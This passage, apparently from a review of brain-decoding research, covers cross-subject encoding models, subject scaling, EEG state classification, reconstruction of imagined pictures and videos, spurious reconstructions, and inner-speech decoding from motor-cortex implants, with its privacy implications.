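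A decoder has to work with one person's noisy scan rather than an average. If the prediction matches that scan only through the response everyone shares, the correlation between them is roughly 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. That is weak for any one location in the brain, but a decoder can combine thousands of locations over many seconds. Fitting TRIBE v2 to up to an hour of a person's data made its predictions two to four times as accurate as a linear model's trained only on that person.

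For speech, Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, cut the fitting data to ten minutes. Their model treats each brain region's response as a sum:

response of person *s* = shared response + deviation of person *s*

The shared part can combine 100 patterns of activity in a region, while each person's deviation can combine only 15, so fitting the deviation takes little data. For someone new, the model starts with the average deviation of the people it was trained on. Moussa and Toneva trained the model on scans of six people watching *Friends* and tested it on 324 others listening to stories. It predicted the groups' average responses better than TRIBE v2 did, although TRIBE v2 had to run without its video input.

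Ten minutes of a person's own data improved RABBiT's predictions most in the higher-level language regions, where brains differ most. Semantic decoders use these regions, so these differences may be a large part of what still protects a person from a decoder trained on other people, and ten minutes of listening removes some of that protection.

Both groups tested how well their models predicted brain activity, rather than how well they decoded text. But an encoding model that predicted the responses of people it wasn't trained on well enough could replace the Texas decoder's alignment session.

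Encoding models can also generate training data. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) uses generated scans to teach a picture decoder about things missing from a person's own training pictures. So far, generated data has been a poor substitute for real scans. BrainCoDec, for example, had low accuracy after training on simulated voxels alone.

### More people or more hours

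The clearest evidence that training on more people helps comes from *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The study used scans of 177 people who had watched the same four films for the Human Connectome Project. One frame from each second of film gave 3,127 pairs of frames and brain responses per person, or 52 minutes' worth. The network has no parts specific to any individual. It turns a scan of the whole brain into a CLIP embedding and picks the frame whose embedding is most similar.

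Kong and colleagues tested the network on people it had no data from. After training on one person, it picked the right frame out of 100 only 2% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. After training on 167 people, it was right 45% of the time, and refinements to the training raised this to 50%. Two other types of network reached 42% and 34%, so the effect doesn't depend on one design. But as with The Pictorial Cortex's film result, similar-looking frames make the task easier than it sounds.

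A person is also easier to decode if the training recordings come from people like them. For one man outside the training set, a network trained on 50 men scored 36% and one trained on 50 women scored 27%. In another single-person test, training on the 20 people whose brain responses were most similar to the new person's gave 21%, and training on the 20 least similar gave 2%. Finding the most similar contributors requires some of the person's own responses to known pictures, but selecting contributors by sex requires no brain data from the person.

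In *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment*, Truong, Kokate and Delorme (2026) extended this kind of test to EEG and many more people. Each person had watched the same 3.4 minutes of an animated film. The researchers trained decoders on recordings from between 10 and 1,863 people and tested them on 108 others. The decoders had to identify which of 101 moments in the film a two-second recording came from.

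Training on recordings from fewer than about 50 people achieved little. With more people, accuracy rose steadily to about 8%, or eight times chance, without levelling off. The best decoder started from REVE, an EEG model pretrained on 25,000 people, and gained about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the training group. Decoders that started from random weights improved more slowly.

Accuracy keeps rising as the training group grows, but slowly. Extending the group to all eight billion people alive would take another 22 doublings, and at the same rate per doubling, accuracy would reach only about 28%. Longer recordings might change this, but one short clip isn't enough to estimate by how much.

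The decoder also did no better than chance when Truong and colleagues applied it unchanged to a second film, no matter how many people they had trained it on. After they refitted its final step to that film, it could recover some information about features such as brightness, motion and faces. Training on more people had thus improved how the decoder processed EEG in general, but not how it linked a new film to the brain's response.

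An earlier study, *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025), compared eight datasets covering 84 people and 498 hours of EEG, MEG and fMRI. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data from each person, but adding people improved it little and sometimes reduced it. In the dataset with the most people, going from 24 to 48 people made no significant difference.

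*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* reports a similar result for heard speech. For three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, the decoder ranked the correct passage in its top ten, out of about 2,000, 27% of the time. For people with about four hours each, it did so 6% of the time. Training one decoder on several people worked no better than training a separate decoder for each person.

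Much of the conflict comes from who the researchers tested. Both studies decoded people who had contributed training data, and another hour of a person's own recordings improves their decoder more than an hour of someone else's. When the person has contributed no data, only other people's recordings can improve the decoder. The 2025 picture study also had at most 48 people in any dataset, and Truong and colleagues saw almost no benefit in that range either.

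Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, measured the effects of people and time together, testing only on people absent from training. They trained five networks to recognise sleep stages, imagined movements or abnormal EEGs, and fitted the errors with a formula of this form:

error = *A* × (recording per person)^−α + *B* × (number of people)^−β + floor

If β is 0.5, halving the second term takes four times as many people. No amount of data removes the floor. For abnormal EEGs, the number of people was the main limit, and a few minutes from each person gave about 90% of the possible gain. For sleep stages, recording time mattered more for most of the networks. When the researchers held total recording time constant, it made little difference whether they used many people or longer sessions with fewer.

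Other people's data can also replace some of a person's own. In *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a joint text decoder using fMRI, MEG and EEG recordings from 159 people who had listened to English, Chinese, French or Dutch. In one experiment, they removed 60% of each person's training data, which cut a semantic similarity score to about 90% of its original value. Adding other people's data raised the score to 94–97% of the original when those people had listened to the same language, and to 92–94% when they had listened only to other languages.

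These are small changes on a lenient measure, since the decoder still got about 80% of words wrong. Each participant had also supplied the remaining 40% of their own data. The result shows that data from other people can reduce the calibration a person needs, but not that it can replace calibration for text.

### Recognising states and reading content

Large-scale training has most helped decoders that classify a person's state, such as a sleep stage, an emotion or an illness. In *BrainCoT*, Gui, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on over 70,000 hours of EEG and recordings from inside the skull, from more than 11,000 people. They turned the labels in 18 datasets into question-and-answer pairs, with questions such as "Which sleep stage does this segment belong to?" The model writes out features of the signal, such as low power in some frequency band, before giving its answer.

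Gui and colleagues then applied BrainCoT to 12 datasets without further training, and its accuracy averaged 67.4%. With only its output layer retrained, the best rival model reached 63.6% using 1% of each dataset's labelled training data and 67.7% using 10%.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the AUC. For a two-way task, this is the probability that the model scores a random person or segment with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

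| What BrainCoT had to recognise | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sleep stage, two datasets | 95% and 92% |
| Alzheimer's disease, two datasets | 82% and 72% |
| Schizophrenia | 74% |
| Parkinson's disease | 64% |
| ADHD | 59% |

None of the 12 tasks involved what a person was seeing, hearing or thinking. Models that classify sleep stages transfer well between people because each stage changes the rhythm of activity across much of the brain for many seconds, and the changes are similar in everyone. Power in a frequency band reflects these changes but contains almost no information about which word a person heard.

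Identifying sleep stages also yields far less information than identifying heard words. Perfectly identifying one of five equally likely sleep stages gives 2.3 bits for each 30-second segment. In the same time a person can hear about 75 words, and identifying each of them from a list of 50 would give over 400 bits.

Classifying states can still reveal things people want to keep private. The AUC for schizophrenia is far too low for a diagnosis, but an employer or insurer could misuse even a weak prediction. Making that prediction would not require any labelled data from the person.

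Comparisons of many models show the same divide between states and content. *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 networks on 36 EEG tasks, using 94 datasets. The best scores were close to their ceiling for sleep stages, seizures, age and sex. Decoding words, speech, pictures and video remained hard for every model.

Overall, the foundation models in NeuralBench were only marginally better than small networks trained from scratch. One of these small networks, CTNet, came third in the fullest version of the comparison with about 150,000 weights, while REVE, one of the two models ahead of it, has 69 million. Pretraining did seem to help with decoding content, though, since REVE had the best results for sentences, speech and video.

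*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 foundation models with 25 conventional models on 57 tasks, including sleep, emotion, mental workload and illness. The foundation models did better on most tasks. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) found that leading foundation models did best on large clinical datasets, but carefully tuned small networks matched or beat them on small datasets.

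Banville and colleagues suggested testing whether pretraining helps more when labelled data is scarce, as it would be if subjects cooperated little. Chen and colleagues found that it helps less. Pretraining raised scores by an average of 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labelled data and 8.2 points with all of it. Increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours raised scores on people absent from the labelled training data by only 4.2 points, and larger models were not consistently better. Pretraining on unlabelled EEG therefore makes labelled data more useful but does little to replace it.

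### Why one person's refusal matters less

Kong and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings from 167 people, and it reached 45% accuracy on other people who had contributed nothing to it. Refusing to take part in training would therefore not have protected them.

In the trend that Truong and colleagues measured, accuracy on people outside the training set grows slowly as participants are added, which limits both what developers gain from recruiting more people and what a boycott could achieve. As a rough estimate from that trend, accuracy would have fallen by less than a thousandth of a percentage point if one of the 1,863 training participants had refused, and by about one point, from 8% to 7%, if half had refused.

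A developer also wouldn't need many volunteers. In their picture-decoding study, Banville and colleagues estimate that a 7-tesla scanner, the kind used for the Human Connectome Project films, costs $1,093 an hour. At that price, scanning 167 people for 52 minutes each would cost about $160,000. Kong and colleagues avoided that cost because the recordings already existed.

Truong and colleagues likewise reused EEG recordings from a collection made for research on mental health and learning disorders in children. Withdrawing data later is of limited use, because a trained model can keep circulating without the recordings it was trained on. Meta, for example, has published TRIBE v2's weights for anyone to download.

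A person can still prevent decoding by refusing to be recorded. But a rule that required consent only from the people who supply training data would leave out everyone else the decoder can be used on.

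## From seen and heard material to imagined content

Most of these decoders recover pictures or speech that an experimenter presented. People who worry about mental privacy usually care more about memories, plans and daydreams. The 2023 Texas decoder could recognise stories that participants silently told themselves, but researchers had asked them to do this. Later decoders also recover some imagined content, though less accurately than seen or heard content, and mostly when researchers have specified what to imagine.

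### Seen and imagined pictures

Looking at a picture sends signals from the eyes into the visual cortex, while imagining one sends signals from higher brain regions back to visual ones and produces weaker, coarser activity. The two kinds of activity overlap well for meaning, such as what kind of object is present, but poorly for exact shapes and positions. Researchers can therefore train a decoder on seen pictures and apply it to imagined ones, though it works less accurately.

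*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compiles published scores that show the size of this loss. Volunteers memorised a set of pictures, each paired with a letter, and imagined a picture in the scanner when they saw its letter. Human raters compared two reconstructions, one from the correct brain recording and one from a different brain pattern, and chose the better match, so guessing would score 50%.

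| Decoder | Seen | Imagined | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 5.9 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.2 |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 8.4 |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% | 11.3 |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 26.1 |

A sixth decoder did no better than chance on either kind of picture. The imagined scores include six concept words that had no seen version, so the columns don't cover quite the same items. Without those words, the drops range from 4.7 to 25.5 points.

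A decoder's score on seen pictures poorly predicts its score on imagined ones. MindEye2 scored highest on seen scenes, at 90.6%, but fell to 64.8% when people imagined the scenes and to chance when they imagined simple shapes. MIRAGE, which was designed to improve imagery reconstruction, scored almost as high as the best decoder on seen pictures, and its score dropped much less on imagined ones. Some of the loss therefore comes from how decoders are built rather than from a limit in the brain, so it could shrink without the person doing anything differently.

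It is unclear how far the gap between decoding seen and imagined content could shrink. If imagining produces the same brain pattern as seeing, only fainter, noise limits how much a decoder can recover. If it produces a different pattern, a decoder trained on imagery might recover much more. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing recordings could be used to test whether amplifying the signal is enough or the decoder has to learn new weights.

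The scores look high partly because the test offers only two options and the researchers averaged repeated attempts at imagining each picture. In an older test of imagined shapes, raters picked the right one 83.2% of the time, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison was right only 51.9% of the time. The reconstruction scores in the review also come from only two sets of recordings, covering 11 people.

### Why unprompted thought has no answer key

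To score a decoder, researchers need to know the right answer. For a seen picture, the answer is the picture. For an imagined one, they only know what they asked the person to imagine. Someone told to recall a photograph of a beach may picture a different beach, or think about lunch. Zhang and colleagues express the problem as a limit on how wrong a measured error can be:

| error against the requested picture − error against the imagined picture | ≤ difference between the requested and imagined pictures

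Nobody else can measure how accurately a person imagines a picture, because only that person has access to the imagined picture. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, since someone who imagines a picture inaccurately may do so in the same way every time.

Researchers keep the difference between seen and imagined content small by using pictures that people already know well. Every study in the review that scored a reconstruction against an image had people recall a picture they had memorised before the session. No study had an image to compare with something a person had made up. For concept words, raters could only judge whether the reconstruction suited the word.

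A decoder will turn a recording of unprompted thought, such as daydreaming, into a picture. But nobody can tell how often the picture is right, because the subject wasn't asked to imagine a particular thing to compare it with.

One partial solution is to ask people to imagine new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square, which researchers can draw but never show to them. Another is to ask people to draw or describe afterwards what they imagined. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, six people each memorised three written descriptions, imagined the scenes about 26 times each, and sketched them at the end of the experiment. Decoders trained only on seen pictures and captions also worked on these imagined scenes. Studies of dreams use what people report after waking.

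All these methods depend on a person who follows instructions or reports honestly. If the person is unwilling, an interrogator could check a decoded thought only against the outside world, for example by trying a decoded PIN on a phone. None of the imagery decoders described here can recover anything as exact as a PIN.

Even honest reports of what someone imagined may not match their brain activity. People with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form mental images. When they try to imagine something, a decoder can still identify it from activity in their primary visual cortex, although a decoder trained on activity recorded while they look at things fails. A decoder could therefore correctly identify what a person tried to imagine, even if they sincerely deny having pictured it.

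### Descriptions of remembered videos

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) turned memories of videos into sentences. Six people each spent about 17 hours in an fMRI scanner. For nearly 12 of those hours they watched 2,180 short, silent clips. In later sessions they watched 72 of the clips again and recalled them with their eyes closed.

The decoder uses linear regression to convert brain activity into the numbers that a language model assigns to captions of the clips. It then searches for a sentence that matches those numbers, starting from a meaningless placeholder and replacing or adding words over 100 rounds. Another language model supplies words that fit the context, and the program keeps the candidates that best match the decoded numbers. For a clip of someone jumping from a waterfall, it went from "spring flow" to "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge", according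 to Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It*.

From these descriptions, a program could identify which of 100 clips people were watching about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When people were recalling a clip, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best participants. These figures come from averaging five viewings or recollections of each clip, although single recollections also produced understandable descriptions.

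Horikawa trained the decoder only on brain scans of people watching video clips. Someone who agrees to be scanned while watching videos therefore also supplies the data needed to decode their later memories, much as scans of someone watching silent films can supply the data needed to decode language.

The recall task made decoding much easier. Participants practised matching each clip to a written description, and read the description just before they closed their eyes. After each attempt, they saw the clip again. Reading the description could by itself have produced some of the decoded meaning, so Horikawa also ran the decoder on brain activity recorded while participants were reading. Accuracy was lower than during imagining for every participant and close to chance for most, which suggests that the decoder relied mainly on imagining.

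The results also suggest that people couldn't protect a visual memory by refusing to put it into words. The decoder was about as accurate without data from the brain's language regions, and it wrote in English although the participants were native Japanese speakers.

The sentences could have made sense only because a language model suggests the words. Horikawa trained another version of the decoder on captions with their words in random order, and it produced relevant words in an incoherent order. In the normal version, the numbers decoded from the brain matched the generated sentence better than the same words rearranged, so the brain data did influence how the sentence described who did what to whom. But Horikawa didn't test unusual events, such as a man biting a dog, and the decoder may be biased towards what usually happens. This would be a serious flaw in an investigation, where the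 event in question is often unusual.

Huth and Horikawa told Scientific American that their decoders cannot discern private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said. On the project's website, *Mind Captioning*, Horikawa says the method takes many hours of cooperation and that using it on dreams or mind-wandering would need further research. The published paper adds that alignment between people could reduce those hours.

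### Imagined words from people new to the decoder

Imagined speech is harder to decode because nobody knows exactly when a person is thinking each word. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) tried to control the timing by recruiting 17 musicians, who memorised two Bach melodies and two excerpts from the poem *A Visit from St. Nicholas* and passed a test on them. During MEG recording, they heard each 27-second piece ten times and imagined it ten times, with a clock-like visual metronome to keep them in time.

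The method converts imagined speech into something a decoder of heard speech can use:

recording of imagining → predicted recording of listening → word

For each participant, the researchers trained both steps on the other participants only.

They first checked how much information survived the conversion by identifying which of the four pieces a recording came from. Chance is 25%.

| Recording | Accuracy |
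|---|---|
| Listening | 72% |
| Imagining, unconverted | 30% (not significantly above chance) |
| Imagining, converted to predicted listening | 34% |

Accuracy after conversion was therefore nine points above chance. This check also needed labelled data from the new person, because it compared each converted recording with that person's responses to hearing the four pieces.

The word test needed no data from the new person. The decoder ranked 76 words from the poems, and for imagined words it did better than chance for every participant. Maghsoudi and Shamma show these results only in graphs, but they were well below the results for heard words. When people heard the words, the decoder ranked the right one first 9% of the time, against 1% by chance, and in the top ten 54% of the time, against 13%.

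The decoder was tested on new people, but every word it had to recognise came from the two poem excerpts used in training, so the study doesn't show that it could decode a sentence someone made up. Each word also came at a fixed time in the recording, so a decoder could beat chance to some extent by tracking how much time had passed. The researchers tested the conversion step against versions trained on mismatched recordings, which is a good control for this, but they compared the word rankings only with nominal chance. A test with a new poem would be more convincing.

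Accuracy in the conversion step rose steadily as the researchers trained on more people, so larger datasets will probably help. The new person supplied no labelled data for the word test, but they still had to memorise verse and recite it silently in time with a clock, which an unwilling person could pretend to do.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

A decoder's output can look excellent even when its accuracy is this low. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-examined two published decoders that use brain activity to guide an image generator. For one of them, they shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed the link between the recordings and what the person had seen. They then generated five images from each shuffled recording and kept the one most like the true picture. Many of the selected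 images looked convincing.

The decoder's original developers had also shown the best of five images. This kind of selection has a large effect. If a random image has a 20% chance of resembling the target, the chance that at least one of five does is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%

Random images can often resemble the target because the possible targets are not very varied. Both decoders used the Natural Scenes Dataset, and Shirakawa and colleagues found that its pictures fall into only about 40 groups, each describable by a single word such as "giraffe" or "airplane". The same groups appear in the training and test pictures.

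The limited variety also restricts what a decoder can learn. A decoder based on linear regression predicts a new picture's features by blending those of its training pictures:

predicted features = Σ *m*(*i*) × features of training picture *i*

The brain recording determines the weights *m*(*i*). If the training pictures form tight groups, the predictions tend to stay close to those groups, an effect Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. The image generator then draws a sharp, detailed picture of something typical of the group. The person may have been looking at a giraffe, but the generator can invent the animal's pose and the trees behind it.

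To test this, the researchers removed one group at a time, such as skiing, from the training data. The decoders' feature predictions then often placed none of the skiing pictures in the right group. On another dataset, which had little overlap between training and test pictures, the decoders produced realistic images even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes.

The image generator also limited the reconstructions. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave it a picture's true features instead of features decoded from a brain, it produced the right kind of scene but didn't reproduce the original. An older decoder without a text-guided generator did reproduce the scene in this test and handled the second dataset much better, so the failure isn't inherent in reconstructing pictures from brain activity.

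MindEye2, Brain-IT and ZEBRA also reported results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, often using two-way identification. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how well a decoder would do on such a test if it recovered only the category of each picture. With *k* equally common categories, and a probability *q* of being right when the two options come from different categories,

accuracy = (1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × *q*

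With 40 categories and *q* = 1, accuracy is about 99%. A high two-way score is therefore good evidence that a decoder recovers categories, but little evidence that it recovers detail. Recovering the category may be enough to invade someone's privacy, since learning that a person was thinking about a hospital could matter more than learning what the building looked like.

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) proposes decoders in which each feature depends on only a few voxels, which could reduce the collapse. If *s* out of *d* voxels matter, the number of training examples needed grows roughly as *s* log(*d*/*s*), which is much less than *d* when *s* is small. Such decoders might therefore recover unfamiliar pictures without enormous training datasets.

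### Checking whether the brain made a difference

The basic control is to run the same decoder on the wrong recording. Zhang and colleagues define a measure called neural dependence:

neural dependence = average score with the right recording − average score with a recording from another trial

If a decoder scores 80% with the right brain recordings and 75% with the wrong ones, only five percentage points depend on what the brain was doing in that trial. Using a wrong recording from the same category makes the test stricter, because a decoder that detects only the category "dog" and makes up the details would score equally well with a brain recording for any other dog.

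Such controls are not yet routine. Zhang and colleagues checked ten imagery studies and found that one fully reported a suitable control and five partly reported one. The study with the full report classified imagined objects rather than reconstructing pictures.

The scoring method needs checking too. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) describe a reanalysis they co-wrote of a study that reconstructed imagined pictures. Images built from decoded CLIP features scored about 75% in a two-way test that also used CLIP features, but near chance by pixel correlation, which was not used to build them. The CLIP test therefore mostly confirmed that the decoder had produced images that matched CLIP features.

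Language models cause the same problem for decoders that turn EEG into text. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brain-CLIPLM* that when the brain signal is weak, a powerful language model may write fluent sentences from its own training. They therefore use EEG only to recover a few keywords, and have a language model build a sentence around them. Seven words chosen from a list of 100 carry 46.5 bits of information, while a 20-word sentence drawn from the same list carries 132.9. By this rough measure, the language model would supply about two thirds of the sentence even if every keyword were correct.

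Their system placed the right sentence in its top five 67.6% of the time, and control tests showed that the EEG keywords contributed information specific to the sentence. But the system had two kinds of information that a person thinking freely doesn't provide: the collection of sentences participants were reading from, which the language model could search, and eye-tracking records of when they looked at each word.

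### Protection from weak decoding and harm from false readings

The best imagery results come from cooperative people who repeatedly imagined something specified in advance, and most of the scores come from choosing between two options. An interrogator would therefore learn little from a single recording of an unwilling person's thoughts. But weak decoding would not protect that person from an interrogator who didn't know it was weak and might believe whatever the decoder produced.

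Kamitani and Shirakawa use Bayes' theorem to show how little a realistic picture should change anyone's mind:

odds that it is genuine, after seeing it = odds before × P(convincing | genuine) / P(convincing | spurious)

In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, a ratio of 1.06. Someone who was 10% confident that a reconstruction was genuine should become only 10.5% confident after seeing that it looks realistic. Suppose instead that the test is to identify the true picture among 100, and that genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%. The ratio is then 90, and the same person's confidence should rise to 91%. A photorealistic image is only weak evidence of the first kind, though it can easily feel as strong as passing the identification test.

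An investigator could also repeat the best-of-five mistake accidentally. Suppose the police suspect that a man hid something in a forest, generate several images from his brain recording, and keep the one with trees. The shuffled-data experiment shows that this can produce a good match even when the recording contains no relevant information. The image generator might also turn a vague impression of a person holding something into a person holding a knife. The man could not prove that he had been thinking of something else, because there is no outside record of his thoughts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current reconstructions of imagined pictures are unsuitable as evidence of memory or intent.

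False readings could also harm patients whom the technology is meant to help. Doctors might use imagery decoding to look for awareness in people who cannot respond. A family could conclude that a patient is conscious from a realistic picture that came mostly from the image generator. They could also conclude that the patient is not conscious because a reconstruction failed, although the cause might be a weak signal, a poor decoder or a lifelong inability to form mental images.

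## Inner speech in people with implanted electrodes

When a decoder fails to recover imagined speech from outside the skull, the cause may be a noisy signal. Results from implanted electrodes better indicate what a decoder could recover if recording were no longer the main limit. People with speech implants want the decoder to work, but they run the risk that it will pick up more than they mean to say.

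If the distinction Ienca discusses holds, this risk should be small, because many speech implants record from motor areas, where activity is closely tied to a deliberate attempt to speak. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four people with paralysis. Participants found it tiring to keep trying to speak, so the researchers also wondered whether they would rather imagine the words, according to The New York Times (2025).

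All four people were in BrainGate2, a clinical trial of brain implants. Three had ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and the fourth had had a stroke about 19 years before joining. Each had four or six arrays of 64 electrodes in the motor cortex and nearby areas. Kunz and colleagues call them T12, T15, T16 and T17. The first three could make sounds, but untrained listeners couldn't understand them. T17 was on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

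### A weaker version of attempted speech

The researchers chose seven short words and recorded brain activity while participants tried to say them, mimed them, imagined them in three different ways, heard them, or read them silently. In three of the four participants, a simple classifier classified the words more accurately than chance in every condition (chance was 14.3%).

T12's decoder recognised 72.6% of imagined words and 97.9% of the words she tried to say. For T16, the classifier did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%). A speech implant may therefore pick up some of what other people say to its user, and those people haven't agreed to be recorded.

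Each word produced much the same pattern of activity whether the person tried to say it or only imagined it, but the pattern was weaker for imagined words. In T12, the patterns for different imagined words were about half as far apart as those for attempted words. This counts against the more reassuring possibility that inner speech produces separate patterns that a decoder of attempted speech would miss.

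One difference does separate the two. Kunz and colleagues averaged the activity over all seven words and found a consistent shift between trying to speak and imagining:

motor-intent direction = (average for attempted speech − average for inner speech) / length of that difference

To find the direction in neural activity that separates attempted from imagined speech, the researchers had to mix attempted and imagined words at random. Neurons' firing rates drift during a session, which could create a false difference between separate blocks of trials. When the researchers removed activity along this direction, a decoder still recognised the words about as well but became much worse at distinguishing attempted from imagined speech. The signal was present even in participant T17, whose attempts to speak produced no visible movement.

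The recording therefore contains both the word and evidence of whether the person meant to say it. Developers can design a decoder to use that evidence to protect inner speech, but this safeguard is optional.

### Imagined sentences in real time

To decode whole sentences, a network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the person was producing or imagining, and a language model turned the sounds into words. The researchers trained the network on up to an hour of prompted inner speech and on earlier recordings of the same person trying to speak.

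With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 24% of words wrong for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, tested with T15 and T16, the error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. These large-vocabulary tests covered only 69 sentences in three sessions. The lowest large-vocabulary error rate is about ten times the 2.5% that an implant has reached for attempted speech.

The small-vocabulary scores are also better than they would be in conversation, because they exclude every word the system doesn't support, as Jones (2026) shows in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

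A secondary test by Kunz and colleagues matters more for privacy than these scores. They trained decoders only on sentences that participants had tried to say, then tested the decoders on imagined sentences. The decoders did better than chance for all three people, although T12's decoder produced many extra and repeated words. Someone who trains an implant only by trying to speak therefore also supplies labelled data that can help decode their inner speech.

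Everyday use can add to this data. The training set for T15 included his own sentences that the implant had decoded correctly. A person who talks through an implant all day therefore keeps producing labelled data outside training sessions.

### Counting and remembering without instructions

All of that inner speech was prompted. With spontaneous inner monologue, as with other unprompted thought, researchers have no record of what the person was thinking to compare with the decoder's output, a problem that Jain (2026) raises in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*. Kunz and colleagues therefore used tasks in which people often talk to themselves and the researchers know roughly what they would say.

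In the first task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them for a joystick movement. The researchers didn't tell her how to remember them. During the delay before she moved, classifiers could distinguish between two possible directions at each of the three positions in the sequence with better than chance (50%) accuracy.

The signal could have come from planning the hand movement, so the researchers ran two control tasks. One used a single arrow, which is too simple to need rehearsing, and the other used a drawing of three connected lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. The classifiers failed in the same brain area on both tasks. When the researchers asked T12 to remember arrows either in words or as an image, decoding was significantly better with words. A decoder trained on direction words she had tried to say aloud also performed above chance while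 she silently remembered them.

The effect was weaker in T16. Without instructions, only the first arrow was decodable, and only once she began the movement. When she was told to remember in words, classifiers identified the first direction 61% of the time.

In the second task, T15 and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 that had a particular shape and colour. Here the researchers used a decoder trained on prompted inner speech. They first limited its output to the numbers from one to twenty, with no preference for counting order. The output would rise by one at each step if the decoder recovered every number in a one-by-one count, and would show no trend if it was guessing. They then repeated the test with the ordinary large-vocabulary language model.

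In the third task, the same two people thought about prompts such as a favourite film quote or tried to clear their minds.

| Test | T15 | T16 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numbers only: average rise per step | 0.48 | 0.33 | No trend when they imagined ordinary sentences |
| Counting, full vocabulary: number words per trial | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0 and 0.09 when they imagined ordinary sentences |
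| Verbal prompts: words decoded per trial | 22.3 | 9.3 | 5.8 and 4.6 when they tried to clear their minds |

The upward trend in the decoded numbers was extremely unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of a few in a billion. But the decoder recovered little of the count when it wasn't set up in advance for counting. If each participant counted one by one, they thought of at least ten numbers per trial, and the full-vocabulary decoder found at most about one in five of them for T16 and fewer than one in 20 for T15.

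The results for the verbal prompts are even weaker evidence of mind reading. The decoder produced more words when people were probably thinking in words, but the results don't show that the words were right. Most of the sentences were gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues withheld the sentences, partly because they couldn't tell whether these reflected the participants' thoughts and partly to protect the participants' privacy.

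These tests are still good evidence that an implant can pick up inner speech that participants weren't asked to produce. The ethicist Nita Farahany took the counting result to mean that the boundary between private and public thought may be blurrier than people assume, according to ZME Science's *Brain implant translates silent inner speech into words but critics raise fears*.

Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may be limited to concrete verbal thinking, such as counting, rehearsing something or recalling song lyrics. This would include silently repeating a PIN, though the researchers didn't test that. T12's results suggest that remembering something as a picture rather than in words might be a countermeasure. However, she had time to practise switching, and most people don't choose how they think before every thought.

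### Training a decoder to ignore inner speech

Kunz and colleagues tested one protection for people who use attempted speech and another for people who use inner speech.

For decoders of attempted speech, the researchers changed the training labels. An ordinary decoder learns only from sentences the person tries to say. The protected version also learns from imagined sentences labelled as silence, so it can learn to use the motor-intent signal and produce nothing when that signal is missing.

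The protected decoders remained about as accurate on attempted speech and were much less likely to respond to inner speech. Kunz and colleagues used a strict test, counting a failure whenever a decoder produced even one speech sound during an imagined sentence. They plot the failure rates but don't give exact numbers. Each participant's test set had only 30 sentences, so a decoder that never failed in the test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

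The researchers ran this test on stored recordings, not in live use, and they prompted the imagined sentences, as they had in training. The decoder might respond differently to counting and rehearsing, which are the kinds of inner speech users are most likely to produce by accident.

This protection requires the user to supply recordings of inner speech so that the decoder can learn to ignore it. The researchers labelled these recordings as silence, but they knew the words because they had prompted every sentence. Anyone who kept the list of prompts could use the same recordings to train a decoder of inner speech.

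### A silent password

A decoder of inner speech can't ignore all inner speech, so the second protection is a password. The system shows nothing until the user imagines saying "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because it sounds distinctive and people rarely think it by chance.

T12 tested the password in real time. She imagined each of 40 sentences twice, once with the password and once without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. Decoding what she wanted to say was much less reliable. After the system had unlocked correctly, it got 43% of words wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary.

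The 98.75% figure combines two kinds of error. The system can miss the password, which makes the user try again, or unlock without it, which reveals a private thought. Only the 40 trials without the password measure false unlocks, and even if the system had handled all 40 correctly, the true rate could have been as high as 7%. Even a 1% rate could still matter in daily use, because someone who silently spoke 1,000 sentences a day would have about ten of them revealed.

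The test conditions were also unusually favorable for detecting the password. Half the sentences began with it, and the researchers had set the language model to expect that proportion. Outside the laboratory, a user might think for hours without wanting to unlock the decoder.

### A second team decodes the same recordings

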